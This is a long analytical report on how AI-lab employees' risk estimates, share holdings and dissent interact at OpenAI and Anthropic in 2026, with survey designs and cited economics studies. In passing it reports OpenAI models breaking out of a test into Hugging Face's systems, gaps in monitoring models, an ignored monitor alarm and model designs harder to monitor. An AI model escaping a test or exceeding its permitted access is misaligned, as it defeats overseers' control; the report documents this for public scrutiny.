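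The largest drops in concern come from people outside the frontier companies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He found current models better aligned than he had expected and was hopeful about using AI to oversee AI. Moving from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second requires evidence about twelve times as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where it doesn't. The evidence in the example of the engineer and the breach was less than twice as likely in one case as in the other.

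Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the nonprofits FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he had become confident that current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. One reason was that models learn a good deal about human values from their training text. Another was that each model improves only gradually on the last, so developers have many chances to fail and learn from their mistakes.

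His departure illustrates a selection effect. If safety researchers who stop worrying move on to other work, those who remain will be more worried on average, even when the evidence is reassuring. A poll of safety teams would then miss some of the people whose concern had fallen the most. It could also miss people who, like Coxon, left in despair.

### What a before-and-after survey would have had to ask

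An outside body would have had to survey the same employees twice, perhaps in March and November, to measure how the events of 2026 affected their opinions. Anthropic's August poll can't serve as either survey because it came after the breach and didn't ask about catastrophe.

The March survey would have needed to ask for:

- the probability of a defined catastrophe by a defined date
- the year in which the respondent expected AI to do most AI research by itself
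- the chance that a model would break out of a test and into another company's systems before the end of the year
- the chance that their employer would delay a profitable model on safety grounds
- the share of their colleagues who they thought were seriously worried.

The November survey would have repeated these questions, except the one about a breakout, and included two new ones about whether respondents had used an unreleased model and whether they would give their manager the same answers. If concern had risen most among people who had thought a breakout unlikely, the breach would be a good candidate for the cause. The pace of progress would be a better candidate if concern had risen most among people who now expected automated research sooner. Asking people why they changed their minds would help less, since even Altman's explanations varied between July and September.

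The survey would have to follow individuals because hiring can hide a rise in concern among existing employees. In a hypothetical company of 4,000 people, 1,200 are worried in March. By November, 400 people have left, half of them worried, and 1,200 have joined, 240 of them worried. Among the 3,600 who stayed, the number worried has risen from 1,000 to 1,260, or from 28% to 35%. The company-wide figure has barely moved, from 30% to 31%, because only 20% of the new recruits are worried.

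Separating colleagues' influence from the effect of evidence would be harder, because people who work together see the same test results. Comparing teams would be best. If concern had spread to people without access to the new models, mainly those who worked beside people with access, colleagues would be the more likely cause.

Measuring how free employees feel to speak would take a different technique, called a list experiment. A random half of respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half also see a fifth, such as "My company's work could cause human extinction." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of staff agree with the fifth statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer. If this figure stayed level from March to November while more people admitted the fear under their own names, employees would have become more open rather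 than more afraid.

The technique needs many respondents. With 1,300, about as many as answered Anthropic's poll, the margin of error would be around 11 percentage points either way. The hidden figure would have to change by about 15 points between the two surveys before anyone could be confident it had changed.

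## Do pay and company shares distort judgement of risk?

No study has measured whether owning shares in an AI company changes how dangerous its employees think AI is. Research on bankers, debaters and whistleblowers makes some effect plausible, and the exit agreements OpenAI used until May 2024 showed how a company can use shares to keep people quiet. But the Anthropic employees with the most money at stake are reportedly the most frightened. If money distorts their judgement, it probably does so in a less obvious way than by making them feel safe.

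### What employees stand to gain

Much of the pay at frontier companies comes as equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees own it only once it vests, usually in instalments over several years. Jacob Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no open market for them. Companies can let staff sell through tender offers, in which investors buy the shares at an agreed price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anyone who can't take part has to wait to sell. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of shares that he can't sell until some time after the company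 goes public.

Anthropic's staff reached that point on 19 November 2026, when the company went public at $83 a share. The final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under staff options and 1.03 billion under other awards, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The value of these awards has changed a good deal since. The table combines the share counts with prices from Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026), MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), then divides by the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September.

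| | Share price | Value of staff awards | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $232 billion | $43.9 million |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $312 billion | $58.9 million |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $272 billion | $51.4 million |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $247 billion | $46.7 million |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $229 billion | $43.3 million |

In the three trading days after the first close, the average employee lost about $8 million on paper. Few held shares worth less than they cost, since the average option lets its holder buy a share for $2.91.

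These averages are a poor guide to what a typical employee has. They include awards that haven't vested and some that may belong to former staff, and they leave out shares that employees already own outright. Holdings are also very unequal. Cameron cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If those estimates are about right, the typical holding is nearer $10 million than $44 million. The seven co-founders have about $19.9 billion each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026).

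Employees can't sell most of this yet. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their vested shares on the first day, in November, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. They have to hold the other 55% for longer. MarketWatch reports that restrictions on about 1.3 billion shares, some owned by business partners, end in four stages between 15 December and 2 February. Until employees can sell, bad news that lowers the company's share price also reduces the value of their savings.

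Staff at Google and Meta can sell their shares as soon as they vest, and the share price depends heavily on advertising as well as AI. A safety scandal at Google DeepMind would probably cost an engineer there a much smaller fraction of their wealth than the same scandal at Anthropic would cost an engineer at Anthropic.

### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

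OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity, which is pay already earned, from departing staff who would not agree to keep quiet. A California employment lawyer called this "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. Other companies often offer departing staff extra money to keep quiet, but someone who would rather talk can turn the money down and be no worse off.

Sam Altman replied that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity", and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later, Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his claim that he hadn't known. Altman had signed incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI very broad powers over former employees' shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats this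 as evidence that he did know. He could have signed a long legal document without reading every clause. It is harder to defend the leadership as a whole this way, because another executive had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose vested units.

Altman's first claim may well be true, but the threat could still have done harm, because the company would have had no need to carry it out if everyone obeyed. If a former employee with $2 million of shares thought there was a 5% chance that the company would cancel those shares, speaking out had an expected cost of $100,000.

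Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The next month OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing people who had signed.

Anyone who took former employees' silence before May 2024 as a sign that they had few complaints was misled. Outsiders couldn't correct this mistake because the agreement restricting what former employees could say was itself secret.

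### Buying silence and changing belief

OpenAI's agreement gave frightened employees a reason to keep quiet, but no reason to be less frightened. Shares might also change what employees believe, by giving them a reason to want the danger to be small. Outsiders can't tell the two effects apart because in both cases they see an employee who doesn't complain.

In an anonymous survey, employees who keep quiet to protect their shares would admit their fears, while employees whose shares had changed their minds would still report little fear. After selling, those who had kept quiet could speak the next day, but those who had been sincerely reassured might take years to reconsider, or never do so. A law against agreements like OpenAI's would help only the employees who were keeping quiet.

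Ordinary share awards can also keep employees quiet without any special agreement. An employee who loses her job usually loses her unvested shares. If she has $3 million still to vest and thinks criticising a launch would add ten percentage points to her chance of dismissal, the criticism has an expected cost of $300,000. The effect on the share price would matter much less to her, because one employee's objection rarely moves it.

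### Why someone might believe a dangerous job is safe

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (George Akerlof and William Dickens, 1982) explains how sincere complacency could arise. The workers in its model choose between a safe job and a dangerous one. Those who take the dangerous job can reduce their fear by persuading themselves that the work is safer than it is. This belief tends to last, so they later turn down safety equipment that is well worth its price, thinking they don't need it.

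Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people have some control over their beliefs, for example by choosing which evidence to look at. In their model, workers start out knowing the real danger and deceive themselves only as far as the comfort of a low estimate outweighs the harm from acting on it. A law requiring safety equipment can then leave workers better off even though they would never have bought it themselves.

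A simplified version, which is not in the paper, shows how large the self-deception might be. Let p be the true risk of disaster and q the risk that the worker chooses to believe in. Fear costs the worker f × q, so f measures the comfort gained from a low belief. Acting on a mistaken belief costs c × (q − p)², so c measures how much the worker's own mistakes hurt. The total cost is lowest when

q = p − f/(2c).

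At that point, lowering the belief a little further would save exactly as much fear as it added in bad decisions.

Suppose the true risk is 10% and f is 0.01. If c is 1, the worker believes the risk is 9.5%. If c is 0.1, the worker believes it is 5%. A lower estimate offers the same comfort in both cases, but being wrong has milder consequences for the worker in the second.

This makes it unusually easy for people to deceive themselves about AI. A roofer who decides he can't fall may be dead within a week, so his c is high. An engineer who builds billing software at an AI company can halve her estimate of the extinction risk without making extinction noticeably more likely. Her c is close to zero because almost nothing she does depends on her estimate. Shares could increase the self-deception by raising f, since a low estimate would then protect her plans for the money as well as her sleep.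 In the example with c at 0.1, doubling f to 0.02 lowers her estimate from 5% to zero.

Real beliefs are less flexible than the formula implies. An engineer who watches a model escape from a test can't just decide that it didn't happen. The formula shows the direction of the pressure and who is most exposed to it, but its numbers are only illustrative.

### When denial spreads through a company

Akerlof and Dickens considered workers one at a time. *Groupthink* (2013), by the economist Roland Bénabou, models how one person's denial affects a colleague's. In the model, denial spreads if it harms colleagues and tends to limit itself if it helps them.

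For example, suppose a safety test goes badly at a company whose staff can't easily leave or sell their shares. If an engineer accepts the result, her dread does her 4 units of harm if her colleagues accept it too, because together they will fix the problem. It does her 9 units of harm if they ignore the result, because she then has to live with a danger that nobody is dealing with. If she ignores the result, her bad decisions do her 6 units of harm whatever the others do. She will therefore accept the result if her colleagues accept it (4 is less than 6) and ignore it if they ignore it (9 is more than 6). The same people with the same evidence could settle into either acceptance or denial, and each state would be stable.

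Denial that helps others has the opposite effect, giving them less reason to avoid the truth. If everyone at a struggling start-up is a little too hopeful and works harder as a result, the company's real prospects improve, and the truth becomes less painful for each employee to face.

Bénabou also found that realism and denial spread from bosses to their subordinates, because a boss's mistakes affect a subordinate's future more than the subordinate's mistakes affect the boss's. Staff should therefore find it easier to face the danger if their chief executive tells them there is a 20% to 30% chance of catastrophe. But if he is too optimistic about the company's ability to handle the technology, they will probably copy that optimism.

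Restrictions on selling shares should make harmful denial more contagious, because people who can sell have less to lose from their colleagues' mistakes. This applies to dangers that would mainly hurt the company, such as a leak or a lawsuit, but not to extinction, since selling shares wouldn't protect anyone from it.

### Evidence from bankers, debaters and whistleblowers

The theory would matter little if professionals with a lot of money at stake always knew the truth and just kept quiet about it. Many people believe that bankers did this during the American housing bubble, selling packaged mortgages they knew would fail. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested this belief in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014).

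The researchers traced the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities, and compared them with those of 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers outside property law. If the managers had known that prices would collapse, they should have sold their homes or put off buying, but on average they did neither. Some groups of managers were especially eager to buy second homes or move to more expensive ones between 2004 and 2006, just before prices fell.

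The managers' house purchases are better evidence of what they believed than statements to a reporter would be, because they were risking their own money. The study is strong evidence that most of them were sincerely wrong about housing, but weaker evidence that their pay was the reason. People who were already optimistic about the market may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance, and large bonuses may simply have let them buy more houses.

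It would be hard to repeat the study at an AI company. An employee who sells shares as soon as she can may fear a catastrophe, or may not want all her savings in one company. Ho advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers because he thought competition made the frontier companies overvalued, not because he feared a catastrophe. There is also little protection against human extinction for employees to buy.

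Random assignment can establish cause, and competitive debating already uses it. Organisers assign debaters a side at random, so those arguing for a motion start out with the same opinions, on average, as those arguing against it. For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed debaters at international competitions after they had learned their side, and paid them for accurate answers to factual questions related to the motion.

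Debaters' answers shifted towards the facts that suited their side, and they became too confident that their side had the better case. The shift was smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, but it remained after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments. Paying ten times as much for accuracy didn't remove it either.

The debaters were experienced and knew their positions had been assigned at random, but they still came to believe some of what they argued. Employees who defend their company to journalists, friends and job candidates do something similar for years. The experiment shows that having to argue a position can change what people believe, but the debaters had no financial stake in the result, so it doesn't show how much one would add. At Anthropic, the usual case for the company also includes the claim that AI is very dangerous, so making it repeatedly might increase both an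 employee's fear of AI and her faith in the company.

The best evidence that equity discourages employees from reporting wrongdoing comes from accounting fraud. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied companies that had misreported their finances. These companies gave ordinary employees more share options while they were misreporting. Among them, those that gave out more options were less likely to face a whistleblower.

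This fits the idea that managers use options to keep people quiet, though the study can't rule out other explanations. A company that inflates its profits may hand out more options because it looks successful. Staff who expect the share price to rise may trust their managers more and check the accounts less closely, in which case the options would have changed what they believed. Fraud is also easier to recognise than a risk of catastrophe. An accountant who finds false invoices knows that something is wrong, while an engineer who thinks her company is underestimating a danger may worry that she has misjudged it.

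### How to test for the effect inside an AI company

To test whether shares affect views on risk, a study could compare employees in the same job whose shares are worth very different amounts by luck. The size of an employee's fortune depends heavily on the share price in the week they were hired. Comparing rich employees with poorer ones would not isolate the effect of shares, because the rich ones mostly joined early, when the company attracted people who already feared AI.

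Suppose a company gives every new engineer on a team shares worth $400,000. One engineer joins when the price is $10 and receives 40,000 shares. Another joins two months later, after a funding round has doubled the price, and receives 20,000. If the price later reaches $83, the first engineer's shares are worth $3.3 million and the second's $1.7 million. The gap comes only from when they joined, and people hired two months apart are unlikely to differ much in their views on AI.

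With several hundred such pairs, a researcher could ask half of the people about risk under their own names and half through a method that hides individual answers. If those with more money reported less fear only under their own names, the shares would be leading them to hide their fear, whereas less fear under both methods would mean the shares had changed their beliefs. Anthropic has the hiring dates and award records and can survey its staff, so it could help an outside body run this study now.

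### Why the richest employees may be the most worried

Owning shares probably doesn't simply make people less worried about risk, at least at the top. If it did, wealthier employees would be less worried. But Samuel Marks's impression is that senior colleagues are the most concerned, and senior and early employees hold far more shares than anyone else. Amodei has one of the largest fortunes at Anthropic and gives a 25% chance that things go really badly.

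The theory can accommodate this, since distortion depends on f divided by c. An executive has more to gain from a comforting belief (f), but his decisions also matter much more (c). If f is ten times higher for him than for a junior engineer and c is forty times higher, his distortion is a quarter of hers. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity, and some choice of numbers will fit any result.

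Selection may also be part of the answer. Suppose early employees arrived thinking there was a 40% chance of catastrophe, and ten years of rising share prices would lower anyone's estimate by a quarter. They would now say 30%, while later recruits who arrived at 10% and hadn't yet changed their minds would still say 10%. The early employees would be richer and more frightened than the recruits, even though their shares had biased them more.

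Wealth might also make it easier to be honest. Someone with $100 million can afford to lose half of it, but a recent recruit with a mortgage and unvested equity may not be able to risk a frank conversation with her manager. The pattern Marks noticed would then partly reflect who feels able to talk.

Most importantly, a large stake may distort an employee's belief about whether her company should carry on, even if it doesn't change her view of how dangerous AI is. In the calculation about staying in the race, a careful company that took part removed 2.5 percentage points of risk and added some by speeding up its competitors. If it actually adds three points, it should stop. An employee who wants it to continue can persuade herself that it adds only two without lowering her estimate of the overall danger, so a poll on the chance of catastrophe wouldn't detect the bias.

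Employees' beliefs about how much their company's participation speeds up other companies are also easier to distort than their beliefs about whether AI is dangerous. Many people outside the company have opinions about the danger, and new test results keep arriving, but hardly anyone can check how much one company speeds up the others. A survey designed to detect motivated reasoning at a frontier company should cover both beliefs.

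Owning shares could even increase some fears. The shares are worth most if AI becomes enormously powerful, so employees who own them have a motive to believe that it will. Ho told Roytburg that most colleagues were relaxed about the industry's heavy spending because they expected recursive self-improvement soon. He doubts it will come because he thinks models are bad at choosing which experiments to run. If people want to believe in self-improving AI because it would justify the share price, that belief may also give them more to fear.

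Giving the money away reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, which at Fore's figure would still leave each of them about $4 billion. Donors who want to fund good causes also have a reason to want the shares to do well, as do the organizations they fund. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's escaped models, relies on a $36 million grant, and the next wave of such funding depends on the AI companies going public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Some of the outside experts who check the companies' claims therefore have a little of the insiders' interest in the share price. Anthropic itself treats the problem as real. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can choose most of the company's directors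 and whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

### Is the alarm a form of marketing?

Some outsiders think incentives explain the fear itself. In their view, a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning in September 2026, when Anthropic was weeks away from marketing its shares. Axios reports that many people took his post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing.

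This argument has some merit. Fear and hype share the premise that AI will soon be extraordinarily capable. A company can also choose which sincere opinions to publicise. If Anthropic's leaders thought that frightening posts would hurt the flotation, they could have asked staff to wait until December.

But this explanation doesn't fit the record well as an account of what employees believe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has given similar warnings since about 2014, years before Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton, who has no product to promote, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Amodei wrote his 2022 memo about the danger for his own staff, and outsiders saw it only because of a court case, so it is unlikely that he wrote it to impress investors. The prospectus did warn investors of existential risks, but such warnings partly protect a company from being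 sued, so this one is weak evidence that Anthropic was using fear to sell shares.

The September warnings also put the flotation at risk. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the flotation had to stop until Coxon's claims were investigated, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. A company would not normally plan marketing that could stop its own share sale. The sale went ahead anyway, and investors ordered enough shares to make it the biggest flotation on record, so the warnings didn't put buyers off, though it isn't known whether they attracted any.

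Rejecting the marketing theory means accepting that employees' fears are sincere, but they may still be mistaken. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, told a reporter that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. The marketing theory and the theory that shares make people complacent are both attempts to explain employees' views without evaluating the reasons for them.

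### What Jacob Coxon's shares can prove

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He is right, and this rules out the suspicion that he was promoting the IPO.

The sacrifice is also good evidence that he meant what he said. Someone only mildly concerned could have waited eight weeks, collected the shares and then resigned. Axios contrasts him with people who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Their fears may have been just as strong, but they gave up less by resigning, so their resignations are weaker evidence of those fears.

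How much weaker depends on what he gave up, but neither the size of his award nor the value of the OpenAI shares he still owns is public. The shares matter because a person with a fortune in one company can more easily afford to give up an award from another. They also give him a stake in Anthropic's main rival, so in principle he could gain if his accusations drove customers or investors from Anthropic to OpenAI. That motive seems unlikely to have mattered much, because he accused both companies and the slowdown he wants would hurt OpenAI's share price along with everyone else's. If anything, the OpenAI shares make his warning slightly more believable, because he was still arguing against his own financial interest.

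Forgoing pay does not show where a belief came from. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a committed pessimist about AI before he took either job, and that he timed his resignation for effect with help from like-minded friends. Goertzel is hostile to Coxon but accepts that his fear is sincere. If Goertzel is right about the order of events, the resignation is still evidence of conviction, but much weaker evidence that something inside the labs would alarm a neutral observer. It would be more informative if an engineer joined a lab with no fear of AI and, after four years, gave up $10 million because of what she had seen there.

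## What happens when employees object or leave?

An employee who thinks the company is taking too much risk can object, resign or keep quiet. Most of what outsiders know about these choices comes from events at OpenAI. Its executives dismissed a warning about how the company monitored its models, months before those models attacked another company in 2026. Around the start of October, it fired three safety researchers for reasons the two sides still dispute. Objections have changed decisions at technology companies, but in the known cases they usually needed publicity to do so. Resignations attract more attention than objections, but they are weak evidence about the people who stay.

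### Exit, voice and silence

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or try to change it from inside. These choices are usually called exit and voice, after the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. Voice is also more effective when listeners know the speaker could leave.

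Hirschman asked why Nigeria's state railway didn't improve as it lost freight to lorries. The government covered its losses, so losing customers did it little harm, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained the most. An AI company that can replace a worried researcher within weeks is in a similar position, because the resignation does it little harm and removes someone who would have objected to the next decision.

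Many unhappy employees neither leave nor object. *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, explains how a whole workforce can fall quiet. It argues that managers who fear criticism, or who think disagreement is unhealthy, keep decisions to themselves and react badly to unwelcome news. Employees swap stories about what happened to people who spoke up, and come to believe that objecting is useless and dangerous. When Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees from several industries, 85% remembered at least one worry they had kept from a boss.

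Doubting that managers will act, or expecting to be penalized for objecting, can be enough to keep an employee quiet. Suppose an engineer would value a fix to a safety problem at 100 units and expects to lose 10 units of goodwill by objecting. She should speak if she sees more than a 10% chance that managers will act. After watching them ignore a colleague, she might put the chance at 5% and say nothing. If she instead sees the company fire a colleague, she might expect to lose 30 units, and would need a 30% chance of success. OpenAI's staff had reason to revise both estimates in the autumn of 2026.

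### Warnings before the breach

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the employees' statement that no extra safeguards followed and calls for OpenAI to replace its management.

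The emails are better evidence than most leaks because the employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. The executives' reply is also revealing because, by this account, they appealed to the release date instead of arguing that the monitoring was good enough.

The emails don't prove the executives could have prevented the breach. Better monitoring might have stopped the models, or it might have set off an alarm that nobody acted on in time. In a later incident, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, the monitoring system raised an alarm, but the training run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. This detail comes from 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of an essay by David Robinson, who had just left the company's safety team.

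It would also help to know how many warnings the executives receive. If 200 reach them each year and only a few prove right, overlooking one of those few is easier to understand. But the exchange doesn't seem to have been unusual. Current employees and independent security researchers saw it as part of a pattern, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article. Outside researchers had found ways to read OpenAI staff's internal messages, source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and the company at first took little notice of them too. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

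OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some development, and he accepted that it needed to improve faster. A reporting channel wouldn't have helped the two employees much, since they had already reached the top of the company and needed a way to make someone act.

### The October dismissals

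Two days after the Times article, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but didn't say what the information was or who received it.

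All three gave their side a week later in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Two of them had worked on monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe three quite different situations:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The letter's account is that he tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them.
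- **Balesni** was seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and believed senior people supported the work.
- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

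They also deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but they write that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

OpenAI said the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

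The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether the three broke them and whether that was the real reason. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes rules that were still changing during an unprecedented investigation. The letter leaves room for an honest mistake, since the three write that they don't "believe" they went beyond their jobs and that Korbak "made every effort" to comply. OpenAI could also have punished a real breach that it would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. An outsider could rule that out only by seeing the policies as they stood at the time and how the company treated other people who broke them.

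What Korbak and Balesni shared is the most important missing fact. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, made this point in a post that 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes in Chinese. He doesn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thinks the kind of information is crucial to whether such a drastic step was justified. If Korbak gave METR trade secrets unrelated to the breach, many companies would have dismissed him, but if he gave METR facts it needed for the investigation, OpenAI punished him for cooperating with investigators it had invited in.

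OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent three outside researchers a document on safety and security after checking it for anything sensitive. He had also angered managers by giving board members a memo about weak security, and he said the company made clear that the memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

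In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal. An employee who objects may also have broken rules, but a company that wants to remove a critic has a reason to look for violations. Five disputed dismissals in two and a half years are grounds for suspicion, but the public evidence doesn't settle who is right in any of them.

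Colleagues may become more cautious whichever side is right. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which of her own conversations are safe, so she may avoid outside experts altogether. Going to a reporter anonymously has also become riskier. By February 2026, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, documents and email, and used it to work out who could have known the leaked information in news stories. AIWI describes this tool in a collection of cases in which insiders spoke up.

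### When objections changed a decision

The same collection includes more encouraging cases. Jack Poulson, a Google researcher, spent about a month asking managers to explain Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was secretly building for China. He then resigned and campaigned publicly against it, and Google abandoned the project. Shane Jones of Microsoft found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, would make violent and sexual pictures. After he wrote to regulators and senators, Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on sale.

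Google executives blocked publication of Timnit Gebru's research on the risks of AI, which her manager had approved, and forced her out. Thousands of people signed a letter of protest, members of Congress asked questions, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement when he left OpenAI, which helped end the company's practice of requiring departing employees to stay silent to keep their shares.

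AIWI finds that all six people it names tried internal channels first, that their concerns then went outside the company, and that some change at the company followed each time. These cases may not be typical, because AIWI chose the 22 it published (six named and 16 anonymous) from more than 70, and people are more likely to remember a whistleblower who achieved something. AIWI also doesn't always establish that the whistleblower caused the change. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but is still unemployed.

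These cases are better evidence that taking a concern outside a company can work than that raising it internally can, since the internal attempts had mostly failed. Only Kokotajlo's case involved a frontier company and the risk of catastrophe, and he helped change employees' contracts rather than any model.

Successful objections inside a company usually leave no public trace. Suppose employees raise 100 serious concerns in a year and managers act on 70 of them. Employees whose concerns were addressed have no reason to call a reporter. If three of the other 30 concerns reach the press, the public will read about three ignored warnings and no successful ones. The same three stories could come from a company that ignored every concern but whose employees rarely spoke to reporters. The Times article therefore doesn't show how often OpenAI's managers listen.

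OpenAI sometimes acts on bad news. In the week that Robinson published his essay, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). We don't know whether anyone had to argue for that decision. If a failed test blocks a launch automatically, an engineer doesn't need the courage to object, and her manager doesn't have to choose between supporting her and meeting the release date.

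### What the people who left said

One of the most consequential departures from an AI company came with hardly any public warning about AI risk. In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years and that several colleagues would join him in a new project. OpenAI described the departure in friendly terms and predicted that the project would focus more on research and less on products. The group founded Anthropic the following year.

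Their worries about OpenAI's attitude to safety became widely known only later. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", and that people with a different one should go and pursue it. He clearly preferred exit to voice. Amodei's group had enough money and talent to create a competitor, whereas Hirschman's dissatisfied customers could only move to an existing one.

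The people who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 gave different reasons. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Jan Leike complained about the company's priorities and a shortage of computing power. Sam Altman agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". Leike's complaint about computing power was specific enough for reporters to check, and Fortune later reported that his team never received the share OpenAI had promised.

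Others were much less critical. Ilya Sutskever, who left in the same week as Leike, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". John Schulman, who moved to Anthropic in August to work on alignment, said a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not the reason. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October because he wanted more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision. A count of "safety departures" would include all five people, although two of them had publicly vouched for the company.

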